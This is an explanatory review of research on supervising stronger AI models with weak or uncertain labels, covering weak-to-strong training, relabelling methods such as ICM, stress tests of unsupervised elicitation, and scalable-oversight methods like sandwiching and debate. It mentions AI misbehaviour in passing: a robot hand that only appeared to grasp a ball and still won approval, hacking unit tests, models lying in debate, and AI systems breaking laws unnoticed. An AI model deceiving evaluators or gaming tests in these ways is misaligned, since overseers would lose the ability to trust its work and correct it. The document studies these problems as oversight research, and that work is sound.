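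The loss did not improve results in every setting. Smaller students did slightly worse with it than without it, and it did little or harmed performance on some datasets, including those where larger models did worse even with true labels. Forcing an even split between yes and no is practical only when there are few possible answers, which rules out tasks like choosing a chess move. The loss also strengthens whatever the student already leans towards, so if the student has misunderstood the task, it will become more confident in the misunderstanding.

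The loss still offers a gentler way to use doubt than a filter does. A label of 0.45 gives way to the student's answer more easily than a label of 0.05, and the case stays in the training data either way. (Burns and colleagues also tried keeping only the judge's most confident labels, which helped only when the labels were very inaccurate.)

### Does the student already know the task?

If labels only show a strong model which task to do, it should need very few of them. Burns and colleagues gave models five correctly labelled examples in a prompt, without further training. Small models did poorly, but on many of the seven language tasks, the largest came close to models trained on the full set of true labels. Five examples with weak labels worked less well than five with true labels, so even a model that needs few examples is sensitive to mistakes in them.

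Burns and colleagues also tested the models with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity without changing the model. Probes trained on true labels reached 72% accuracy on the original models, while full training on true labels reached 82%. When the researchers first trained the models on weak labels and then fitted probes with true labels, the probes reached 78%, noticeably more than the models' own answers after the same weak training. Training on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to find inside the models, even where the models answered incorrectly.

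Pretraining seems to make this possible. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of pretraining checkpoints from two families of open language models, Pythia and OLMo. Only the later checkpoints outperformed their judges, and the transition was fairly sharp.

Yao and colleagues also give a mathematical account, in a simplified model where learning a task means finding the right direction in a space with very many dimensions. A student that starts from a random direction learns almost nothing, even from true labels. Pretraining can place it close enough for weak labels to pull it the rest of the way, or most of it. At a distance r from the right direction, the pull towards the truth is at least

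μr² − φr

where μ measures how strongly true labels would pull and φ limits how far the judge's bias can push the other way. The result is positive only while r is larger than φ/μ. The student is therefore sure to improve until it reaches that distance, and after that the guarantee runs out. Halving the judge's bias halves the distance. The proof covers only students that start within about 6 degrees of the right direction, though in simulations the method worked from as far as about 50 degrees.

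Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove something similar for a small reward model. Their student starts with approximate information about where a useful feature lies, and the judge's scores are enough to locate it. The number of examples required grows with the size of the region the student has to search, not with the much larger space of all possible inputs. The student also retains what it learned about other tasks, provided enough of the network is reserved for them. This result formalizes the pointing argument, but the proof assumes the prior knowledge on which the argument depends, and the method transforms the judge's scores before using them.

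It is less clear whether weak labels could draw out knowledge of superhuman tasks, because the pretraining data will contain no good human answers to them. To test whether such answers are necessary, Burns and colleagues used image models that had learned from pictures without category labels. The judge, an older image classifier called AlexNet, was right 56.6% of the time. A student trained on its labels reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when trained on true labels, which is a PGR of 41.5%. Weak labels can therefore draw out knowledge that a model acquired without seeing human answers. However, people recognise these categories easily, so the result doesn't show whether weak labels can draw out abilities beyond human understanding.

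### When a student should correct its judge

Lang and colleagues explain how a student can correct a wrong label by looking at the cases around it. Suppose a crude rule mislabels a film review, but most paraphrases of that review have the right label. A student that treats paraphrases alike cannot copy the mistake without also getting many correctly labelled reviews wrong, and that would raise its training error. It fits the labels best by ignoring the mistake. In simplified form, their bound is

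student's error ≤ disagreement with the labels + e × (1 − 1.5c) + a penalty for inconsistency

Here e is the judge's error rate, and c measures how well the mislabelled cases connect to correctly labelled ones. The penalty grows when the student changes its answer between paraphrases. If c is 0, the bound includes all of e. A high c can bring the bound below e, which guarantees that the student makes fewer errors than the judge.

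They measured these quantities on film reviews, using the rule described earlier that looks for "incredible" and "horrible". The predictions below come from a tighter version of the bound, and the student's figures come from the worst of five training runs.

| Reviews with a label | Connection c | Rule's error | Predicted limit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
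| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The theory correctly predicted that the student would fix the labels on negative reviews. It did not guarantee this for positive reviews, where the student did slightly worse than the rule. On reviews the rule left unlabelled, the student was wrong on 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones, well below the 50% expected from guessing. This result supports filtering as much as it supports keeping every label. But the rule abstained because neither word appeared more often than the other, and such reviews may be no harder than the rest. When a human judge lacks the skill for a whole class of problems, a mislabelled case may have mostly mislabelled neighbours, leaving few correct labels nearby from which the student could correct it.

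Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, approach the question through misfit, which is the error that remains between the student's answers and the judge's labels after training. For tasks where the answer is a number and the error is the average squared difference, they prove that

student's error ≤ judge's error − misfit

If the judge's error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 6. The proof requires that the student can represent the true answer and any blend of two functions it can represent, and that it finds the closest possible fit to the labels. The judge's answers form a point outside the set of functions the student can represent, the truth is a point inside it, and training takes the student to the point in the set nearest to the judge. The lines from that point to the judge and to the truth meet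 at an angle of at least 90 degrees, so a version of Pythagoras's theorem gives the inequality. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification.

In Charikar and colleagues' experiments on artificial data and on predicting properties of molecules, the gain was close but not equal to the misfit. With eight weak models as judges on one molecular dataset, picking the judge with the lowest error minus misfit led to the best student, but that student's error was 1.07, above the simple inequality's upper bound of 0.90. The conditions of the theorem evidently held only roughly.

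Misfit is easy to measure without true labels, but it indicates improvement only when the student has a better grasp of the problem than its judge. Charikar and colleagues also had the better model teach the worse one, and the misfit then matched the amount by which the student fell short of its teacher. The theorem also makes the worry about imitation precise. If a student can reproduce its judge perfectly, its misfit is zero, and the theorem does not guarantee any gain.

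### How many labels, and from which judge

More weak labels are not always better. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a linear student with the same abilities as its teacher. The student can outperform the teacher, but only when the number of labels falls within certain limits. With too few labels it has too little to learn from, and with too many it reproduces the teacher's errors as well as its knowledge. When the student is larger than the teacher, extra labels can be harmless or even helpful, provided that the student's size is what limits how much of the teacher's error it can absorb.

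These results are for simple linear models, but Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage. The overfitting in the OpenAI experiments is consistent with this. That overfitting also makes the case for filtering less clear, because a filter that discards half the labels might help partly by shortening training.

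*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that a judge's accuracy can be a poor guide to how well its student will do, because the student inherits only the errors it can represent. In one example, the judges have an average squared error of 5 in two different situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. In simulations where the judges' errors were strongly structured, the correlation between a judge's accuracy and its value to the student was only 0.34, compared with 0.70 when the errors had no particular direction. A filter that aims only for the highest share of correct labels could therefore keep labels that are less useful to a given student than the ones it discards.

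A student may sometimes learn which judge to follow. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a method in which the student learns how much weight to give each of several weak models. The student usually gave the most weight to the best performer, without any information about the models' accuracy. Li and Cai prove that this is not guaranteed in general. They construct two situations in which each judge gives the same answer to every question, so no amount of unlabelled data could distinguish one situation from the other. Training on the first judge's labels makes the student better than that judge in one situation and worse in the other.

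A modest number of true labels can resolve the question. In Li and Cai's analysis, the expected loss from choosing a poor mixture of judges halves each time the number of true labels doubles. The number required depends on how many judges are being compared, not on the size of the student. The proofs cover linear students and the experiments use artificial data, so the exact rates may not carry over to language models.

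## The case for correcting or replacing uncertain labels

A developer can keep a question and change its doubtful label, rather than filter out both or train on both as they are. In the earlier worked example, the judge got 160 of 400 hard cases wrong. If the developer knew that these were exactly the programs with several interacting parts, reversing the labels on those programs would make all 400 correct. Systematic errors do the most damage when a model trains on uncorrected weak labels, but they are also the easiest to correct if someone knows the pattern.

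When nobody knows the pattern, the developer can set the judge's label aside and use the stronger model's own answer instead.

### Reading a label in light of what the judge believed

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses an early failure of training on human feedback. Evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and approved. Ordinary training then rewards the hand for stopping in front of the ball. Lang and Forré propose attaching the approval to what the evaluators believed had happened. If a developer knows the evaluators believed they saw a grasp, their approval is good evidence that they want the hand to grasp the ball.

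In the theory, a person cares about certain features of an AI's behaviour and rates it by adding up the features they believe are present:

rating = sum of (believed strength of each feature × its value to the person)

The behaviour's true worth is calculated from the same values but with the actual strengths. The following is a smaller version, with invented numbers, of Lang and Forré's example about code with undetected security holes. Suppose valid code is worth +2 to a reviewer and a security hole is worth −5, but the developer doesn't know either number.

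| Program | Actual features | Features the reviewer believes are present | Rating | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Valid, security hole | Valid | +2 | −3 |
| B | Valid, security hole | Valid, security hole | −3 | −3 |

A model trained on program A's rating as given learns that code with a security hole is worth +2, but a developer who knows that the reviewer believed the code was valid can conclude that valid code is worth +2. Program B's rating of −3 then implies that the hole is worth −3 − 2 = −5, so the developer can correct program A's rating to −3. A filter that dropped program A would also have discarded the evidence about the value of valid code.

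Without program B, the ratings would fit any value for a security hole, including a positive one. Lang and Forré call this leftover uncertainty the ambiguity. It disappears if the developer can reconstruct the true features of every possible program by adding and subtracting the features the reviewer believed the rated ones had. The reviewer can therefore miss security holes often, as long as they recognise some. If people never recognise a certain kind of flaw, their ratings contain no information about how much they would mind it.

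Assumptions can sometimes replace missing ratings. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a developer needs a child's ratings of four stories to work out how much the child values each of four features. Three ratings are enough if the developer assumes that the child likes scary stories exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons.

In practice, nobody has a full list of the features a person cares about or a record of what the person believed about each case. Lang and Forré show that a broader model of the judge can replace the true one if it can reproduce every combination of values and ratings that the true one allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity. Meeting the first requirement can make the second harder to meet, because a broader model may also fit the same ratings in more ways. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but their work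 is theoretical. Practical attempts at correction have had mixed results so far. The noise-correcting algorithm that Zhu and Kang tested did not match the results from clean data, though AI agents at Anthropic have found their own label-correction method.

### Why errors and values are hard to tell apart

Lang and Forré assume that the developer knows the judge's beliefs and needs to learn only the judge's values. Learning both from the labels would be more convenient, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a person's behaviour is not enough to do this. They treat behaviour as the product of a hidden set of values and a hidden "planner", which turns values into actions and contains all of the person's biases. For any behaviour and any set of values, some planner would produce that behaviour from those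 values. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the values and always produce the observed behaviour.

Labelling is a kind of behaviour, so the same problem arises when a reviewer approves program A. The reviewer may want secure code and have missed the security hole, or may have seen it and not minded. More labels would not settle which is true, since the proof already assumes we know how the person would act in every situation. Whatever an AI does based on this evidence, some set of values fits the evidence and makes the AI's choice at least half as bad as the worst choice available.

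Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they find several absurd explanations among the simplest. The person could have no values and act out of pure habit, value exactly what they do, or hate exactly what they do and always choose what they hate most. Each of these needs a program only slightly longer than one that describes the behaviour itself. Reversing both the person's values and the planner that turns those values into actions also adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity barely distinguishes someone who wants secure code and tries to get it from someone who wants insecure code and consistently acts against that wish.

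A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify each bias, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step rather than proving it, and the results depend on measuring length in a reasonable programming language.

They propose adding assumptions about what people want or how people err. They call these normative assumptions because observation cannot supply them. Developers already make one when they use the Bradley-Terry formula, under which a judge usually picks the answer they value more and errs mainly when the two answers are close in value. This assumption rules out the perverse reviewer who wants insecure code, but it also rules out systematic errors. If a judge regularly picks wrong answers that sound confident, the formula treats this as a preference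 for such answers.

The problem is less severe for questions of fact, because a developer who has true labels for some cases can measure how often the judge is wrong and on what kinds of cases. But no answer key could show whether one of the three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study made a mistake or had a different idea of good care.

### Labels from the model itself

A developer who replaces the judge's labels doesn't need a theory of the judge, but does need labels from somewhere else. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, take them from the pretrained model. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together and then trains the model on them. It gives each set a score:

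score = α × predictability − number of contradictions

The method measures predictability by showing the model every question but one with its label, then taking the probability the model assigns to the remaining label. It repeats this for every question and adds up the log probabilities. The weight α starts at 50. The contradictions are simple ones, such as marking two different answers to one problem as correct. Without the penalty for contradictions, the search can give every question the same label, which is perfectly predictable but useless.

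Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

One claim in each pair must be true and the other false, which leaves four possible sets of labels. Two of these mix standards, for example by favouring both honesty and hacked tests, so their labels are hard to predict from one another. The set in which claims 2 and 4 are true gets the highest score. The opposite set, in which claims 1 and 3 are true, is equally free of contradictions, and only what the pretrained model has learned about the word "harmless" makes it score lower. The method therefore depends on the model's prior knowledge at the point where Armstrong and Mindermann show that outside assumptions are necessary.

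The number of possible label sets is far too large to check, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It gives a few questions, typically eight, random labels.
2. It picks another question, with a strong preference for questions that could contradict ones already labelled, and the model labels it with the existing labels in view. It can also return to a question it has already labelled, which allows it to correct earlier mistakes.
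3. If the new label contradicts another, it tries the consistent combinations for that pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by d, it still keeps the change with probability exp(−d/T). The "temperature" T starts at 10 and declines, so a fall of 5 points survives 61% of the time at first but less than 1% of the time once T reaches 1. Accepting some bad changes early on helps the search escape from a poor starting point.

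In Wen and colleagues' tests, this took an average of two to four steps per question. Starting with eight wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately.

The table gives the test accuracy of Llama 3 models after training on labels from different sources, in percent.

| Task | Ground truth | Crowd workers | GPT-4o | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? | 78.1 | | 75.1 | 77.0 |
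| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0 | | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5 | | 77.0 | 79.7 |

ICM came within about a point of ground truth on the three tasks that have it, and it beat crowd labels by 2.5 points on the fourth, helpfulness. The blog task is the closest to superhuman supervision, because people judged only about 60% of the test pairs correctly. The helpfulness result is less impressive because the answers counted as correct were majority votes among four people, while the crowd labels used for training came from one person each. ICM may have avoided individual annotators' mistakes without correcting any that people tend to share.

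Wen and colleagues also made sets of labels with the same accuracy as ICM's but with the errors placed at random. Models prompted with these labels did substantially worse than models prompted with ICM's. Here too, accuracy is a poor measure of how useful labels are, perhaps because ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, are more consistent with the model's existing representation of the task.

### Where human labels still help

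For a more realistic test, Wen and colleagues used a faster version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a second assistant using a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-quality human labels. Another reward model gave the two assistants about the same score on average. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding.

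A direct comparison of the reward models is less favourable to ICM. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the ICM reward model beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6%, but on average it lost to one trained on 5,000. On two very hard test sets, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. In these comparisons, good human labels contained information that the model could not supply for itself, which is evidence against replacing labels on hard cases that careful people can still judge.

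ICM also fails when the model has not already learned the standard. Wen and colleagues set up a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to infer this preference, and ICM did no better than chance.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a theoretical account of why such methods work at all. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the joint probability that a model assigns to them, predicting each answer in light of the previous ones. Choosing the most coherent answers is then the same as choosing the ones that the model can describe most briefly. Among methods that penalise long descriptions, they prove that the best worst-case guarantee comes from the prior closest to the process that produces the right answers. In practice, that prior is a pretrained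 model. (ICM uses a close variant of this objective, so the proof does not apply to it directly.)

This suggests why a preference for simplicity can succeed here but fails in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting. Their measure of simplicity has no built-in assumptions about people, while a pretrained model was trained on human writing, which probably includes many of the assumptions people use to tell mistakes from preferences. That writing also includes the mistakes that people make consistently, and the search for coherence would not remove them.

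### Relabelling what the filter discards

Other methods keep the judge's labels where they seem reliable and use the stronger model for the rest. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method for mathematics. A weak model answers each question ten times, and its confidence is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. A strong model trains on the questions where confidence exceeds a threshold, then answers each of the discarded questions several times. Shi and colleagues add the questions it answers consistently to the training set and train a fresh copy of the strong model on the combined set.

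Stricter filtering improved the labels but eventually lowered the student's accuracy, which motivated the second stage. As the threshold rose, the average difficulty of the retained questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the share of questions on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%.

The table shows the student's accuracy on two standard collections, grade-school problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH), with the PGR in brackets.

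| Models and test | All weak labels | Filtered | Filtered and relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and 70B, GSM8K | 75.2% (7%) | 80.3% (99%) | 81.5% (121%) |
| DeepSeek 7B and 67B, GSM8K | 62.4% (51%) | 71.1% (83%) | 72.9% (90%) |
| DeepSeek 7B and 67B, MATH | 16.8% (66%) | 21.2% (120%) | 21.8% (127%) |

Most of the improvement came from filtering. Relabelling added 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points, and the high PGRs exaggerate its effect because the gap between judge and ceiling was small. In the first row the gap was about 5.6 points, so one extra point of accuracy adds 18 points to the PGR. A third round with the DeepSeek models added another 0.6 to 0.8 points.

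The second filter was essential. When Shi and colleagues added all the strong model's new answers for GSM8K, consistent or not, accuracy fell at three of the four thresholds they tried and stayed the same at the fourth. With the filter, it rose at all four. Under relabelling, questions therefore have to be harder before they drop out, but some still do. The best thresholds also differed considerably between tasks, and Shi and colleagues leave open how to choose them automatically.

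### Predicting what the student knows

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* makes the choice between the two sources of labels explicit. A classifier built on the strong model predicts the probability that the model knows the answer to a question, written P(IK) for "I know". To train it, the researchers had the model answer questions from ARC, a set of science questions with known answers, and recorded which ones it got right. On new tasks, the student trains on its own answer when P(IK) is above 0.8. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions:

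new label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × weighted average of labels on similar questions

A weak label of 0.4 among questions that average 0.9 becomes 0.45, so the judge still has most of the say.

The researchers compared this with Burns and colleagues' confidence loss. The figures below are PGRs for a 14-billion-parameter student with a 1.8-billion-parameter judge. In the fourth column, the researchers trained the student together with the classifier but did not use the classifier to choose labels.

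| Task | Ordinary training | Confidence loss | Classifier trained but not used | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (SciQ) | 45% | 59% | 64% | 71% |
| Yes/no reading questions (BoolQ) | 18% | 33% | 33% | 41% |
| Commonsense reading questions (CosmosQA) | 21% | 21% | 30% | 45% |

The selective method did best on all three tasks. But much of the gain on the first two also appears in the fourth column, so it may come from the extra training on ARC, which uses ground truth, rather than from choosing labels well. The selective method's accuracy was higher than the best rival's by one percentage point or less on each task.

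The larger concern is that the classifier does worse on harder tasks. Trained only on ARC, it ranked a SciQ question that the model could answer above one it couldn't 89% of the time. This fell to 64% on a harder set of commonsense puzzles and to 48% on grade-school mathematics, slightly worse than guessing. A classifier trained on the mathematics problems themselves reached only 69%. The student also falls back on the weak label for every question it seems unable to answer, so those questions stay in the training set with labels that come mostly from a judge who may be no better at answering them.

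### Stress tests for methods without human labels

A method that relies on what a model already finds coherent may pick up a pattern other than the truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) raised this objection to an earlier method, contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS looks for a direction in a model's internal activity along which a claim and its opposite get confident, opposite scores. The paper proves that arbitrary features, not just knowledge, can satisfy this condition, and its experiments show that such methods tend to find the most prominent feature.

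In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods under conditions that ordinary benchmarks leave out. They used bootstrapped prompting instead of ICM, because earlier work had found that it produced similarly accurate labels with much less compute. In bootstrapped prompting, a model repeatedly relabels examples with its previous labels in the prompt. They also tested CCS, other probes of the model's internal activity, and a probe trained only on easy, correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. All the experiments used Llama 3.1 models.

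Features that are more salient than truth can mislead a model. In one experiment, the model had to choose the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. Adding a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers, chosen at random, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation on one solution changed it by less than 5 points, and a different grammatical tense by less than 2. A professor's opinion is probably more salient to the model than punctuation or tense, so these methods may do badly on tasks where people hold strong but mistaken views.

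Canavan and colleagues then used political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, all but one type of method still produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. In a similar test on news comments, the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, but the labels from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

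**Unbalanced training sets.** Real data often contains few examples of the thing a developer wants to detect. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75% of the time. It never used the unbalanced data, so it reached 87% with the 70-billion-parameter model, though only 67% with the 8-billion-parameter model. Imbalance was not always harmful. On mathematics, CCS did as well or better when every training solution was wrong, but significantly worse when every one was right.

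**Questions without a definite answer.** The researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political value claims, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones, and middling scores to the value claims. They measured this by how much of the total spread in scores came from the mathematics:

relative confidence = ½ × variance of mathematics scores / variance of all scores

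Relative confidence approaches 100% if all the political scores are close to the average mathematics score, and it is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. Some methods ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time, but none reached a relative confidence of 60%, so they were about as confident on political value claims as on mathematics. A low figure can also arise when a method gives the two datasets different average scores, as CCS did, partly separating them. A probe trained with true labels, and with value claims marked as undecided, handled the mixture well, so the model contained the necessary information but the other methods did not extract it.

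This matters for any system that would use confidence to decide which labels to replace. The model's own answer has the least authority on value claims, and the methods gave no useful warning there.

### How far ensembles and mixed methods helped

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies, ensembles and mixed methods. An ensemble combines 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that at least some distinguish true statements from false ones. Mixed methods use easy labelled statements to guide the search for patterns in the hard data, either by training one probe on both or by giving more weight to probes that do well on the easy statements.

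In the test on political statements, only ensembles built from the main directions of variation in the model's activity followed factual accuracy better than political leaning. That is progress on one challenge, but no ensemble or mixed method passed 75% on the unbalanced command data or 60% on relative confidence. One ensemble that used the easy statements to set its weights also did poorly on the mathematics itself.

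An unsupervised probe finds a direction but does not identify which end of it means "true". The researchers used whichever end gave the better result, which made the tests more lenient. The tests did not include methods that retrain the model or weak-to-strong methods. Shi and colleagues' relabelling and the selective method might work better, since both keep some labels from a judge, but the evidence for them so far comes from ordinary benchmarks.

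### Failures without an answer key

The researchers could see these failures only because they had ground truth. A developer who applied the same methods to political statements without it would see confident, consistent labels, since labels based on political leaning can be as coherent as labels based on fact. Good results on a standard benchmark would falsely reassure the developer, because the benchmark might contain no feature more prominent than the truth. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. Nobody could build a realistic test set for that task, so a faulty detector might go unnoticed until it failed catastrophically.

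Developers who filter out uncertain labels can measure the gap this leaves by counting the discarded questions. After relabelling with ICM, however, every question has an answer and nothing in the dataset marks the doubtful ones. Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on data with known difficulties built in, though real tasks may contain others that nobody thought to include. Wen and colleagues expect that people will still need to write the principles a model should follow and check that it interprets them as intended, possibly with help from scalable oversight. People would then still have to judge some of the hard cases, so replacing labels reduces the need for good human judgment without removing it.

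## The case for improving human judgment first

Filtering, training on weak labels, and replacing labels all treat the judge's ability as fixed. But a label's uncertainty depends on who is judging and how much time and help they have. Suppose help raised the judge's accuracy on the 400 hard cases in the earlier worked example from 60% to 90%. The full set of 1,000 would then contain 930 correct labels, a purity of 93%, which is close to the 95% that the filter reached by discarding every hard case.

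Help can also backfire if it raises people's confidence more than their accuracy, because a developer who then filters by confidence will keep more wrong labels. Anyone who wants to filter therefore needs to know both how accurate people are and how well calibrated they are, meaning how closely their stated confidence matches their accuracy. Well-calibrated judges are right about 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure.

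### How sandwiching works

To test a way of helping people judge a model's work, researchers need tasks that those people cannot judge unaided but that someone else can check. Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching for this purpose in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues developed it and ran a first experiment in 2022. In sandwiching, the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts know what they want from the model but lack the skill or knowledge to do the task reliably. The model has most of the necessary knowledge but doesn't reliably use it as people intend. The experts can do the task and recognise when someone else has done it well.

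In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice. The model was trained on far more medical research than any doctor has read, along with a lot of outdated and mistaken material. The non-experts can question the model, compare its answers or train it further, but they are not allowed to ask a doctor or consult the medical literature.

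The work runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep trying to improve the model's behaviour until they are convinced it performs well. The experts then compare the result with a model trained under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, researchers revise the oversight method and repeat the inner loop until they can tell whether such methods work and, if not, how often and how badly they fail.

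The experts stay out until the end. If a doctor corrected even a few answers during the inner loop, the model might improve because of the doctor rather than the method. The test also includes the non-experts' decision to stop, since people supervising a more capable model would have to decide for themselves when to trust it. The goal is a method that succeeds in the inner loop on the first attempt.

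### Talking to an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues began with the simplest method they could, letting people chat with an assistant that had 52 billion parameters. They tested it on the exam questions and timed story questions described earlier. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. For each question, they chose an answer and one of five confidence levels. They could also restart the conversation to see whether the assistant would repeat a claim.

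The researchers excluded one person from each group who scored too well alone (84% and 89%), because sandwiching requires people who need help. This left four people per task and removed the people the assistant was least likely to help. In the table, calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Who answered | Exam accuracy | Exam calibration error | Story accuracy | Story calibration error |
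|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 6 | 48.6% | 17 |
| Model, answering directly | 57.2% | 6 | 59.2% | 7 |
| Model, with its best prompting method | 65.6% | 16 | 66.9% | 17 |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 12 | 76.8% | 7 |
| Four people with the model, voting by confidence | 78.0% | 18 | 86.0% | 11 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | | 93.5% | |

People working with the model beat its best score by about 10 points on both tasks, so they were doing more than copying its answers. They learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. On the stories, they asked it for quotations they could look up.

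The confidence results are less encouraging. With the assistant, average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on the exam questions and from 38% to 75% on the stories. Confidence rose more than accuracy on both tasks. On the stories this mostly corrected people's earlier underconfidence, but on the exam questions it left them overconfident.

Filtering by confidence would have helped little. The group gave 84 of its 100 exam answers with the highest confidence. Of those 84, 81% were right, compared with 78% of all 100. Keeping only those 84 would have removed about 10 right answers and 6 wrong ones, leaving 16 wrong answers.

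The experiment was also easier than full sandwiching because an answer key replaced the experts, nobody retrained the model, and participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked. Participants still sometimes accepted the assistant's confident false claims, and Bowman and colleagues did not consider the method reliable enough for high-stakes use.

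### Decomposition, critique and debate

More elaborate methods try to replace a judgment people cannot make with one they can. Decomposition splits a task into parts. A shop owner who cannot review a website's code can still say whether customers should be able to buy without an account. Enough such answers may settle what the site should do, but people may miss faults that arise only when the parts interact.

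A critique points a judge to possible flaws. A reviewer who would never have found a security hole may confirm it once someone points to the line. The critique can itself be wrong, but the hope is that people can check a specific objection more easily than search a whole program.

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers and a person decides which is right. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so a false claim is risky if the opponent can refute it convincingly. Training systems to win should then teach them to avoid such claims, as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie. The dishonest side may win if a lie is simple and its refutation is long and technical.

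Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is correct in half of cases. It represents a bad case of ordinary training on human feedback, where a model learns to win approval and nobody argues the other side.

### Judging critiques of critiques

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested with 32 graduates whether judgment becomes easier as critiques build on one another. At the lowest level, participants answered multiple-choice questions. At the next, they compared two earlier answers, including the reasoning behind them, and gave their own verdict. Above that, they compared two such critiques, and so on.

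| Level | English accuracy | English confidence (1–5) | Maths accuracy | Maths confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 49.1% | 3.1 | 66.3% | 3.2 |
| Critique of answers | 58.1% | 3.3 | 82.5% | 3.9 |
| Critique of critiques | 60.9% | 3.5 | 90.6% | 4.0 |
| One level higher | 67.2% | 3.8 | 93.8% | 4.0 |

Much of this gain comes from using more people. One critique of critiques depends on two answers and two earlier critiques, so it takes about as much work as five separate answers. A majority vote among five answers was 81.8% accurate on the mathematics questions. Critiques of critiques scored about 9 points higher for a similar amount of work. This was the largest advantage among five tasks, and the smallest was 1.6 points.

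The same people then judged answers from AI models on harder questions. On mathematics, they scored 43.8% alone, while the stronger model scored 63.3%. They reached 68.8% by comparing its answers and 70.3% by comparing its critiques of those answers, but fell to 65.6% when another level was added.

The study recorded confidence, but its results include only the averages, which do not show whether people were more confident on the questions they got right. On one set of English questions, average confidence rose very slightly at the highest level while accuracy fell from 67% to 64%.

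### Human debate experiments from 2022 to 2024

The first human experiments found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people who knew a long text write one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Reading both arguments did not improve the accuracy of people who had not read the full text. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, and people were still about as accurate without the arguments as with them.

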